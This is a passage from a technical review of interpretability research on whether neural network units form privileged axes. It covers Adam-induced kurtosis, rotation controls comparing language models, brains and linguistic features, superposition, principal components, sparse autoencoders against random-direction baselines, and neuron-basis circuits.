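If the model represents each feature along a random direction, the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose instead that 1,279 coordinates behave like standard normal draws and one coordinate equals 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. A random rotation would spread the large value over all 1,280 coordinates, changing a typical one by about 0.56, and the kurtosis would fall to about 3. When Elhage and colleagues rotated their model's activations, the kurtosis fell almost exactly to 3.

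The researchers then tested two possible causes of the large values. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, and the standard method treats coordinates slightly differently. Replacing it with a method that treats all directions the same did not remove the large values. Rounding errors could also favour particular axes, but rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its performance.

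They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the kurtosis of the residual stream stayed at about 3. When all the layers shared one rotation, the large values appeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their calculations. Transformers therefore don't need special axes in the residual stream to work well. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was creating these axes as a side effect, but they reached this explanation by elimination and called it provisional.

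Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so they used a small model.

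This is strong evidence that Adam causes the large coordinates in that model, although it comes from a single small architecture. In a comment on the work, Caples explains that gradient descent has no preferred direction, so it could produce features that line up with the axes, but only by an unlikely accident. He adds that it is still unclear exactly how Adam produces the alignment.

Later work shows that Adam can affect more than the choice of axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) classifies training methods by whether they respect rotational symmetry. Gradient descent does, with or without momentum, as do the newer methods Muon and Shampoo, but Adam and RMSProp do not. The researchers trained transformers with Adam from two starting points that differed only by rotations. Some of the resulting weights were 56% apart on a measure that no such rotation could reduce,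 so the two runs had reached different solutions rather than the same solution along different axes.

Milligan (2026) reports in a master's thesis that the choice of axes can also either improve Adam's performance or destroy it. The rotated transformers of Elhage and colleagues performed as well as the original, so the effect probably depends on which part of the network one rotates and on the task.

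Adam is a less likely explanation for the results on AlexNet, since that network is normally trained with gradient descent with momentum. ReLU and dropout are more plausible causes. In a transformer, kurtosis measures how unevenly the activations are spread over the axes, but a coordinate could be 20 times larger than the others without representing anything a person could name. Caples and Neuhaus report early evidence that learned features line up with the large coordinates, but they leave a proper test to future work.

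## Comparing axes across networks and with brains

An unusually large coordinate in one transformer could be an accident of its training. This is less plausible if networks that started from different random weights develop units that respond to the same inputs. Comparing networks also requires no labels or human raters, because one network's units serve as the standard for another's.

De Varda and colleagues point out that whether an axis recurs across networks is separate from whether it is readable, meaning that a person could name what it represents. An axis can have either property without the other.

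### The rotation control

Suppose two networks each have two units and see the same four pictures. In network A, unit 1 is active for red things and unit 2 for balls. In network B, these roles are swapped.

| Picture | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | A, along (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Red box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Blue ball | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
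| Blue box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit in B has a correlation of 1 with one of the units in A. If we rotate A's axes by 45 degrees, the best correlation for each unit in B falls to 0.71. Network A still contains the same information, so the drop must come from losing the axes the two networks shared.

If training left the axes arbitrary, A's axes would be randomly oriented relative to B's. A random rotation would then raise the agreement for some pairs of networks and lower it for others, with no change on average. A consistent drop after random rotations is therefore evidence that the axes are not arbitrary.

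### Measures that a rotation cannot change

The most common ways of comparing networks cannot detect this drop. In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure the distance between every pair of inputs in each network, then compare the two lists of distances. Rotation preserves these distances, so the red ball and the blue box are 1.41 apart in network A both before and after its axes turn.

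Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) has the same limitation. Let X be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average. Linear CKA depends on X only through XXᵀ, which lists the inner products between inputs, and for any rotation Q

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Neuroscientists often use a third method, linear encoding, which predicts each brain response from a weighted sum of all of a model's units. The fitted weights can compensate for any rotation of the units' axes. *A case for sparse positive alignment of neural systems* (2024) reports a case study of brain responses to faces and scenes in which typical encoding analyses did not distinguish a model with matching axes from one with mismatched axes.

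A high score on any of these measures shows that two systems share information or geometry, but the score would be just as high if no unit in one system resembled any unit in the other.

### From convergent learning to sensory cortex

In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues posed the question about separately trained networks in *Convergent learning: Do different neural networks learn the same representations?* De Varda and colleagues cite it for the kind of matching they use, which pairs each unit of one network with its closest counterpart in another. In 2025, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla still described the literature as narrow in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, with studies typically examining a handful of models on one dataset.

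Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested for privileged axes in recordings from several brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on natural images and sounds. They found axes that were consistent between individual people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

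The agreement between brains and networks limits the possible explanations. Parts of the visual cortex respond selectively to faces, places and food. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* that this could plausibly reflect the biological importance of those things. They have no biological importance to an image network, so if one develops similar axes, biological importance can't be the only cause.

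Khosla and colleagues also report that the native axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than rotated ones, and generalise better under biologically realistic constraints. These advantages could explain why both evolution and training would favour certain axes, but the findings don't show that they are the cause.

### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues, including Khosla, applied the same kind of test to language models. They used 12 models from six families, with up to 3 billion parameters. The models were either transformers or Mamba models, which have a different design. They compared one model, Pythia-160M, with each of the other 11 and with a second copy of itself trained from a different random seed, for a total of 12 pairs.

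For each of 627 sentences, they averaged the residual stream over the words. They then scored each pair of models as follows:

1. Take a unit j in the target model Y and find the unit in the source model X whose activations correlate with it most strongly, positively or negatively, on 60% of the sentences.
2. Keep that match, m(j), and measure the correlation again on a separate 20% of the sentences.
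3. Average the results over all d units of the target model.

In symbols, the score is

s = (1/d) Σ_j σ_j ρ(X_m(j), Y_j)

where ρ is the correlation on the held-out sentences and σ_j is +1 or −1, according to the sign of the correlation on the training sentences. They then rotated X by random rotations, leaving Y as it was, and repeated the whole procedure.

The held-out sentences are essential. If all 768 source units were unrelated to the target unit, the best of them would still show a correlation of about 0.17 by chance over 376 independent sentences, but its average correlation on new sentences would be zero.

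The average score was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The native axes scored higher in all 12 pairs, by an average of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two copies of Pythia-160M had the highest native score, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs. The advantage of the native axes therefore doesn't depend on the two models sharing an architecture.

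The native axes have only a small advantage. A random rotation lowers the score by less than a tenth, and even a correlation of 0.27 corresponds to only about 7% of a unit's variance. The rotated score is still higher than it would be if the layer's 768 activations were uncorrelated and varied equally. In that case, the best of 768 random axes would correlate at only about 0.12 with any weighted sum of the activations. The rotated score is probably higher because many units share a few strong patterns of variation, which almost any axis picks up.

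The 12 pairs are also not independent, because every pair includes Pythia-160M. If its axes happened to be unusual, all 12 results would reflect that, and the reported p-value of 0.0005 treats each pair as separate evidence. But the same researchers found a smaller advantage of the same kind in five pairs of Pythia models of other sizes and seeds, which makes a quirk of one model less likely. (One of the five sizes was again 160 million parameters.)

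### Voxels and linguistic features

De Varda and colleagues also applied the same procedure to brain recordings from nine people who read the 627 sentences in a scanner, in two experiments. The targets were voxels in brain regions that respond to language. A voxel is a small cube of tissue whose blood flow the scanner measures. After a random rotation, the average correlation between a voxel and its best-matching axis fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments.

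Noise partly explains the low scores, since even the most reliable voxels responded very differently to the same sentences on different days. The correlation between two sessions averaged 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. But a perfect predictor could still have scored about 0.5, by the standard formula for averaging three sessions. A single axis of a language model therefore predicts only a small part of a voxel's predictable response.

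A voxel also pools the activity of a very large number of neurons, and the researchers smoothed the recordings across neighbouring voxels. The result therefore shows that the models' axes are not arbitrary relative to these regional signals, but not that single units in the models resemble single neurons.

The third comparison's targets were properties that people can name. Three sets used pairs of a correct and an incorrect item: invented words with the right or wrong ending, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and true and false statements about categories, such as that caterpillars are insects or that they are gems. Two more sets used people's ratings of 13,372 words for how strongly each word relates to the senses and for how pleasant, exciting or controllable its meaning is.

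| Target | Native minus rotated, average over layers | Native minus rotated, last layer | Comparisons with a native advantage in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 0.0196 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, first experiment | 0.011 | 0.0105 | 10 of 12 |
| Brain, second experiment | 0.019 | 0.0085 | 10 of 12 |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 0.0839 | 12 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 0.0270 | 10 of 12 |
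| Category membership | 0.046 | 0.0227 | 9 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 0.0417 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 0.0330 | 9 of 12 |

The last-layer figures are the most relevant to the 2013 claim. All eight differences there are statistically significant, and the largest is for word endings. The advantage for the second brain experiment is less than half its value three-quarters of the way through the models (0.0228). It is also the most sensitive to whether matches must have a positive correlation, and became marginal under that requirement. The researchers attribute this to the late layers of one model, the largest GPT-2.

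For readability, these results contradict the strong version of the 2013 claim, that units are no better than random directions. They also extend Network Dissection's finding to language models and to a measure that uses the full range of activations rather than the top 0.5%.

### The best rotation

Random rotations give a lower reference point for the native axes. To get an upper one, de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation with the highest matching score on training data, then tested it on held-out data. The rotation they found scored higher than the native axes for all 12 models on every target.

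For the linguistic features, the gap was large. The best rotation reached average correlations of 0.68 for word endings, 0.78 for grammar and between 0.58 and 0.60 for the other three sets. For the brain, the gap was smaller. When the researchers included every voxel in the language regions, they obtained these averages:

| Brain experiment | Random rotation | Native axes | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
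| First | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the native axes are about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one. De Varda and colleagues call such axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

The comparison puts the native axes at a disadvantage, because the researchers fitted the best rotation to the targets, which the model had no access to in training. When they used one rotation for all the linguistic features, it scored almost exactly as well as a separate rotation for each. But the features amount to only 23 labels and ratings, and each model has hundreds of axes. A rotation can align one axis with each of 23 directions, provided they are not too close together, and leave the rest free. The test therefore shows that one set of axes can suit all these features, but not that it would also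 suit the thousands of other properties that a language model represents.

The gap does establish that most of the information about these features lies along directions that mix units. This is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' view of where to look for meaning, though these directions are fitted to the features and are far from random.

De Varda and colleagues write that the native axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision, both in convolutional networks and in the sensory cortex, than in language models. They suggest that a language model has to reuse the same units for word forms, syntax, meaning and discourse, but they leave open whether the difference reflects language itself or only current models.

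### Sparser readouts and growth during training

De Varda and colleagues also asked how many units it takes to read a feature from a model. They put the units on a common scale, fitted a weighted sum of all the units to each feature, and calculated the kurtosis of the weights. High kurtosis means that a few units have most of the weight. In every model, kurtosis was higher with the native axes than with random rotations, for both the correct-or-incorrect features and the ratings.

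De Varda and colleagues infer that the model itself reads these features from a small subset of units. But the weights come from a regression they fitted, and later layers may use the same activations differently. Removing the units with the highest weights would test this more directly. The researchers say they also did not test whether sparse readouts have the proposed advantage of reducing interference between features.

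To find out when the advantage of the native axes appears, they compared pairs of Pythia models of the same size at 29 points in training. The two models in each pair differed only in their random seed and the order of their training data. Before training, the native axes scored 0.003 higher than rotated ones on average, which is not significantly different from zero. By the end, the difference had grown to 0.014, with increases at all five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most of the growth came late, after about 60 billion tokens of text.

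In the four larger sizes, however, the matching score between units peaked early, between about 500 and 2,000 steps out of 143,000, then dropped and only partly recovered. The rotated score followed a similar course, so the difference between the two scores could rise while both fell. Meanwhile, representational similarity analysis showed the two largest pairs becoming steadily more alike. Someone who used only that measure would conclude that the models were converging throughout training, although their units matched less well at the end than near the beginning.

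### Networks that do not share a basis

Brown and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They compared image networks of the ResNet-20 type, trained from different starting weights, by looking for the best one-to-one pairing of units in each layer:

max over p of Σ_i Cov(X_i, Y_p(i))

Here p is a reordering of the second network's units. They call this the permutation correlation. A value near 1 would mean the two networks have nearly the same units in a different order. The values stayed far below 1, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed them. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks had a lower permutation correlation than two untrained ones. Brown and colleagues concluded that networks do not converge on a unique basis.

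The two studies differ in several ways that affect the result.

| | Brown and colleagues | De Varda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Image networks | Language models |
| Matching | Each unit has one partner | Several target units can share a partner |
| Comparison | Untrained networks, and a perfect score of 1 | Random rotations of the same trained network |
| Question | Do networks end up with the same axes? | Do native axes match better than random ones? |

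One-to-one matching is stricter than matching that lets units share a partner. Suppose network A has one unit for dogs and two for unrelated things, while network B has three identical units for dogs. If B's units can share a partner, all three match A's dog unit and the score is 1. With one-to-one matching, only one of them does, and the score is about 0.33.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Two untrained networks might have a matching score of 0.45 whether or not we rotate them, and after training score 0.30 with native axes and 0.28 with rotated ones. Brown and colleagues would report that training reduced agreement from 0.45 to 0.30, while De Varda and colleagues would report that it gave the native axes an advantage of 0.02. Both would be right, and the larger Pythia models followed roughly this pattern after their early peak. Brown and colleagues did not compute a permutation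 correlation for randomly rotated networks, so we can't tell from their result whether the units in their networks match better than random directions would.

Brown and colleagues also concluded that an earlier sign of convergence arose because wide networks tolerate more noise in their weights. Researchers had found that after reordering the units of one wide network to match another, they could average the weights of the two with little loss of accuracy, which suggested that the units correspond. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging became easier with width even without reordering, and even when one of the two networks was random.

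Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few layers into a second, and kept them fixed while training the remaining layers from new random weights. Fixing only two blocks of layers considerably raised the permutation correlation of the later layers, both in ConvNeXt and in an image transformer. Some of the disagreement between networks therefore seems to come from differences that arise more or less by chance in early layers and that later layers build on.

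Superposition can also hide agreement between networks. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, consider two networks that represent the same features but distribute them differently over their units. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and its best match in the other mixes n independent features equally, their correlation is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features. If each unit in one network mixes a pair of features, (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the units in the other mix the pairs (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the best matches have a correlation of 0.5.

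Longon and colleagues showed that this happens in small networks trained to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. For the features two networks had in common, almost every unit's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. When they separated the overlapping features with sparse autoencoders, agreement rose sharply in the networks with 16 and 32 units, approaching 1 for 32 units. Agreement fell in the networks with 8 units, possibly because they had few features in common.

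These small networks use ReLU, so each has a privileged basis, but that doesn't determine which features go on which axis.

### The contravariance argument

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives conditions under which units in different networks would have to agree. It builds on Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, the informal idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that solve it are more likely to be similar. The paper turns this idea into theorems about two kinds of agreement. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's pre-activations into the other's without losing information. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale.

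Two networks can normally be weakly aligned even if their axes differ, because a rotation is a linear map. The argument is that a nonlinear function such as ReLU removes this freedom. Suppose network B's pre-activations are those of network A rotated by 45 degrees. As in the earlier example, ReLU turns A's pre-activations (−1, 1) and (0, 1) into the same point, but it turns B's rotated versions into two different points. If B's next layer uses the difference, it gives the two inputs different values, while A's next layer gives them the same value. No linear map can turn one value into two, so the networks cannot be weakly aligned at that layer.

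Each ReLU unit puts a bend in the function that the next layer computes, where the unit's pre-activation is zero. A linear map can move a bend but can't create or remove one. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU, their bends must coincide, and therefore their units must too.

This works only for units that the task uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if its pre-activation crosses zero somewhere in the data and the next layer gives it some weight. Yamins and Nayebi define the difficulty of a task, m(ε), as the smallest number of used units in the layer with which a network of the given architecture can bring its error down to ε. If network A has d units in the layer and achieves that error, their first theorem gives

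share of A's units that match units in B ≥ m(ε) / d

If a layer has 100 units and no network can do the task with fewer than 60, at least 60% of network A's units must have an exact counterpart in network B.

The theorem still assumes weak alignment at both layers. A second set of theorems shows that if two minimal solutions to a hard enough task are weakly aligned at the final layer, they are also weakly aligned at every earlier layer. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks is "probably inevitable" on hard tasks, and that the choice between strict and loose measures of similarity matters little in that case.

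The conditions are demanding. Real networks are almost never exactly weakly aligned, so the paper also includes proofs of approximate versions. Minimality is a bigger obstacle. A ResNet-20 widened 32 times is unlikely to be a minimal solution, so its low permutation correlation doesn't refute the theory. The theory also doesn't cover the small networks of Longon and colleagues, because they can compress 64 features into 16 numbers in different ways, and when they do, no linear map connects their pre-activations. AlexNet's last hidden layer has the right form, but dropout encourages spare units there, and a network with spare units is not minimal.

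The theory doesn't cover a transformer's residual stream, where no function like ReLU acts on the coordinates. There are no bends to match, so two models could be weakly aligned throughout and still share no axes.

De Varda and colleagues nevertheless found a small native advantage here. They suggest that it comes indirectly from the transformer's MLP units, which do have a nonlinear function and so could converge across models. Adam adjusts each weight separately, including the weights that connect MLP units to the residual stream. If a coordinate of the residual stream receives most of its input from a few MLP units, it could come to respond to the same things they do. They have not tested this, but one could check whether the coordinates that match best across models have the fewest strong inputs. Robinson (2025) also links units to training, reporting that whether a network develops specialised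 units like those in the brain depends on how it learns, and not strictly on its architecture.

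## Directions fitted to the data, compared with units and random directions

The best rotation that de Varda and colleagues found for each language model matched linguistic features far better than the model's units did, while random rotations did worse than the units. So even where units are not the best axes for reading a network, some directions can be better than others. Szegedy and colleagues compared units only with random mixtures, not with directions fitted to the activations, which may be more readable than either.

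A direction fitted to the data is a weighted sum of units, just as a random direction is. If people can read it, they have learned that this particular mixture of units is readable. That isn't evidence that individual units or arbitrary directions are readable, because the fitted direction mixes units and the data determined the mixture. Its readability also doesn't show where the information is, since every complete set of axes contains the same information.

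### More features than dimensions

If a layer represents more features (properties of the input, such as "mentions a dog") than it has dimensions, some of the features' directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues define superposition as an arrangement in which each feature's direction overlaps at least one other, but a single function, called a decoder, can still estimate every feature from the activation vector to a chosen accuracy.

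One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) have length one and are 120 degrees apart. The table shows the activations and the score along each feature's direction when only one feature is active, with a strength of 2.

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Along direction 1 | Along direction 2 | Along direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
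| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.73 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.73 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Perpendicular axes cannot give each of the three features its own axis here. The plane can hold only two such axes, and no two of the features' directions are perpendicular, so a rotation can align an axis with only one feature at a time. A decoder that uses the three overlapping directions instead recovers the active feature and its strength exactly if it sets negative scores to zero, as ReLU does.

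This works because only one feature is active. If all three are active with the same strength, they cancel out and the activation vector is (0, 0). This is the same vector as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are rarely active together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

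Wide layers can hold many more features with much less overlap. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit: among d directions in n dimensions, at least one pair must have an inner product with a size of at least

√((d − n) / (n(d − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, this is 0.5, which the 120-degree arrangement achieves. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.016.

A classifier can also have more classes than units in its last hidden layer. ResNet-18 has 512 units in that layer and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the class weights w_k can't all be perpendicular. No ReLU follows the class scores to remove the interference, but the prediction is still correct as long as the right class scores highest. In the table, the active feature has the highest score even before the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

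### Polysemantic units without superposition

Superposition makes units polysemantic, but Shi and colleagues show that a rotation can too, so polysemantic units are not necessarily a sign of superposition.

In the earlier code with four units for shapes and four for colours, a rotation that mixes all the axes makes each unit respond to several shapes and colours. The features' directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and reversing the rotation gives each shape and colour its own unit again.

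If the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the units, some rotation gives each feature its own axis. If there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can do this, and researchers need a set of overlapping directions. They can't tell which case applies from the units alone, because superposition is defined by the features' directions, which have to be estimated first in a trained network.

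### Principal components in AlexNet

Principal component analysis chooses axes from data. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The components are therefore a rotation of the units' axes and can't separate features in superposition.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared the components with units in every layer of AlexNet. For each axis, they arranged visualisations of points along it in order, made a shuffled copy, and asked 22 participants which version changed coherently from left to right. Someone who can't see what changes along an axis should be right about half the time. This test is more demanding than finding a theme in the top images, because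 participants have to recognise a progression along the axis.

In every layer, participants did better on average with principal components than with units. The gap was among the largest in AlexNet's two fully connected hidden layers, fc1 and fc2 (the last hidden layer). This suggests that units are not the best axes for inspecting these layers, which supports part of the 2013 conclusion for the kind of network that Szegedy and colleagues studied. It doesn't support the claim that random axes are just as good as units, because Dey and colleagues compared units with fitted axes.

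Dey and colleagues also measured how many axes are needed to account for 80% of the variation in fc1's activations. It took the first 42 principal components or the 2,782 units with the highest variance. On average, k random perpendicular directions in a layer of 4,096 units account for k/4,096 of the variation, so 42 would account for about 1%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,277. Picking the highest-variance directions from a random set, as they did with the units, would lower that number, so it is unclear whether units do better than random directions on this measure.

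No other 42 directions can account for more of the variation than the 42 principal components, so this result was certain. The figure still shows that the layer's activations are mostly confined to a small part of a large space. But a direction with high variance need not have a meaning that anyone can name.

A similar problem affects the ablation test, in which the researchers removed more and more axes, starting with those of highest variance. In most layers, removing components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of units. In fc1, however, removing 42 components takes away 80% of the variance, much more than removing 42 units does. Testing whether the network depends more on the components relative to the variance they carry would require removing equal amounts of variance.

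### Directions towards clusters

Another approach is to group the activation vectors into clusters and use the direction of each cluster's centre. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found that these directions were easier to interpret than single units, both in an image network and in the visual cortex.

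Klindt and colleagues scored each direction automatically by the average similarity of its top five images, as measured by a second image network. They checked this measure on a task that people had already done for the units of a ResNet-50. The task was to use the nine images that most activate a unit to pick which of two other images also activates it strongly. In early layers, the network's choices agreed moderately well with people's, with a score of up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore concentrated on an early layer, with 256 units, in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, which makes the study less relevant to the last hidden layer.

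The top images for each of the 256 cluster directions were more similar to one another than those for the 256 units, principal components, or directions from a sparse autoencoder. But the method almost guarantees coherent top images, because the images farthest along a cluster's direction will mostly come from that cluster. The BERT annotation study explained readable random directions in the same way. The main comparison did not include random directions.

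Klindt and colleagues also repeated the two-image choice test with images that had less extreme activations, including images from a narrow band in the middle of the activation range. Cluster directions still did better than units, and this result is harder to explain by how the top images were selected. The advantage was largest when the judge compared colours and smaller when it compared class labels.

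Cluster directions were more readable than units even in untrained versions of the network, so at least some of their advantage must come from the images and the network's architecture rather than from training.

For every pair of units in the layer, the study also added the two units' activations and compared the sum's readability with that of the more readable unit. Most sums were less readable, though a good fraction were more readable. A sum would score lower than the better of two units about two times in three even if sums and single units had the same spread of readability scores, so one would need the exact proportion to tell whether mixing units damages their meaning. Adding a second unit helped least when the first was already readable, which is also what one would expect if the scores varied at random, since a high score is hard to beat.

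In recordings from 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques, cluster directions were again more readable than single sites. The same was true of 159 neurons in a face-selective area and of voxels in a human brain. Cluster directions also matched better than voxels did between people and between scanning sessions, but this could be simply because combining many noisy recordings tends to cancel the noise.

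The result from untrained networks illustrates a more general problem with fitting. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested fitted maps that translate a network's activations into the steps of an algorithm. To check a map, they changed the part of the activations that supposedly holds one step and looked at whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Flexible nonlinear maps scored perfectly on a grammatical task, even when fitted to language models with random weights that could not do the task. They also proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. A single direction is a much more restricted fit than these maps, but a set of a million directions can fit far more than one direction can.

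### Sparse autoencoders and units

A sparse autoencoder learns such a set. For each activation vector φ, it computes how active each of its features is, then rebuilds the vector from the active ones:

f_i = max(0, ⟨w_i, φ⟩ + b_i)

φ̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, w_i contains the weights that detect it, and b_i and b are constants. Training reduces the sum of the squared error between φ and φ̂ and a penalty on the total activity, so that only a few features are active for any input. There can be many more features than dimensions, and their directions can overlap. In the example with three features in two dimensions, a sparse autoencoder with w_i = d_i and no constants would rebuild every one-feature input exactly.

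Researchers usually judge these features with automated interpretability scores. One language model reads text that activates a feature and writes a description of the feature. The same model or another then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other text, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are. Random directions, an early baseline, scored lower than neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) and lower than learned features in *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable features in language models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

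Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance.

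To test whether the features were just copies of units, the researchers first correlated a random sample of features from the smallest autoencoder with every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the highest correlation with any neuron was 0.3 or less, so even the closest neuron shared at most 9% of its variance with the feature.

They then compared the readability of features and neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, described 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features on average. Opus also rated how well the descriptions fitted the text that activated each feature or neuron, and the features again scored higher. The researchers inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

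This is good evidence that the learned features are easier to describe than the neurons, but the comparison doesn't include random directions. The thresholds also give the features an advantage over raw directions. A feature is inactive on almost all text, so its description only has to cover a few situations, while a raw direction has a score on every token, and a description would have to account for all of them. A fair control would apply similar thresholds to random directions.

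Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the features influence the model. When they fixed a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising a feature for errors in code made the model report an error in a correct program. Lowering it made the model give the output a faulty program would have produced without its bug. These effects fit the features' descriptions, which people had based only on the text that activates them. Such extreme values never occur naturally, so the experiments show that a direction can change the output in a predictable way, but not how much the model relies on it in ordinary use.

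### Sparse autoencoders with nearly random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close to providing the missing control. It compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder stays at or near its random starting values. One version freezes the decoder, which contains the directions d_i. Another freezes the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, lets the directions move only slightly.

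The researchers replaced a language model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its predictions changed. The two fully frozen versions did modestly worse than trained autoencoders. The soft-frozen version did about as well as trained standard ReLU autoencoders, and sometimes better. When a small classifier had to predict a labelled property from only five features, the frozen versions did 3–8% worse than the trained ones.

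A large set of random directions can reconstruct a surprising amount. Take a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 1,048,576 random directions, the number in Templeton's smallest autoencoder. For any activation vector, choose the 300 directions that match it best. Each one matches poorly, with a squared inner product of about 13.7/4,096 for a vector of length one, but these add up to S ≈ 1.0 over all 300. With the best possible weights, the combination recovers a share of the vector's squared length of about

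S / (1 + S) ≈ 0.5

About half of any vector can therefore come from directions that nobody fitted to the data, because there are so many to choose from. This is an estimate of what is possible, and the frozen versions may have achieved less because a trained encoder may not find the best 300 directions.

A soft-frozen direction is also only partly random, because it can move slightly during training. If its inner product with its starting position is still 0.99, it can have an inner product of 0.14 with some direction that the data favour, because 0.99² + 0.14² ≈ 1. That is about nine times the inner product that two random directions typically have, which is about 1/64, or 0.016. The good results of the soft-frozen version are therefore not evidence that arbitrary directions are as useful as learned ones. The fully frozen decoder tests this better, and it did slightly worse.

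Shi and colleagues note that autoencoders with nearly random directions score almost as well as trained ones on several interpretability evaluations, so a high score doesn't show that training found the right directions. A feature that is active only in one small region of the space will often be easy to describe, whatever its direction. The encoder can also learn a sensible pattern of activity even when the decoder's directions are random. Interpretability scores should therefore be compared with a random baseline.

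Other tests separate learned directions from random ones more clearly. In an artificial network whose features are known, researchers can check whether the learned directions point the same way as the true features. Random directions do badly on this test in a wide layer. In 4,096 dimensions, even the best match among a million of them would typically have an inner product of only about 0.08 with a given feature. In a real network, nobody knows the true features, but researchers can test the directions against something they were not fitted to, such as labelled concepts or the units of another network. The rotation tests in Network Dissection and in de Varda and colleagues' study worked this way, and in both the random axes did worse than the units.

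Principal components pass a test of how few directions are needed, since 42 of them replace thousands of random directions. In the test with a million directions, by contrast, the autoencoder can choose a new combination for every input.

### Circuits made of units

Fitted directions don't always improve on units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two by how many components a language model needs to perform a task. They distinguish MLP activations, the values of a transformer's MLP units after the nonlinear function, from MLP outputs, the coordinates that the MLP computes from those values with a linear map and adds to the residual stream.

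They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and measured how strongly it preferred the right form of the verb ("are") to the wrong one ("is"). They then kept a small set of components C, called a circuit, and replaced every other component with its average value. The circuit's faithfulness is

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

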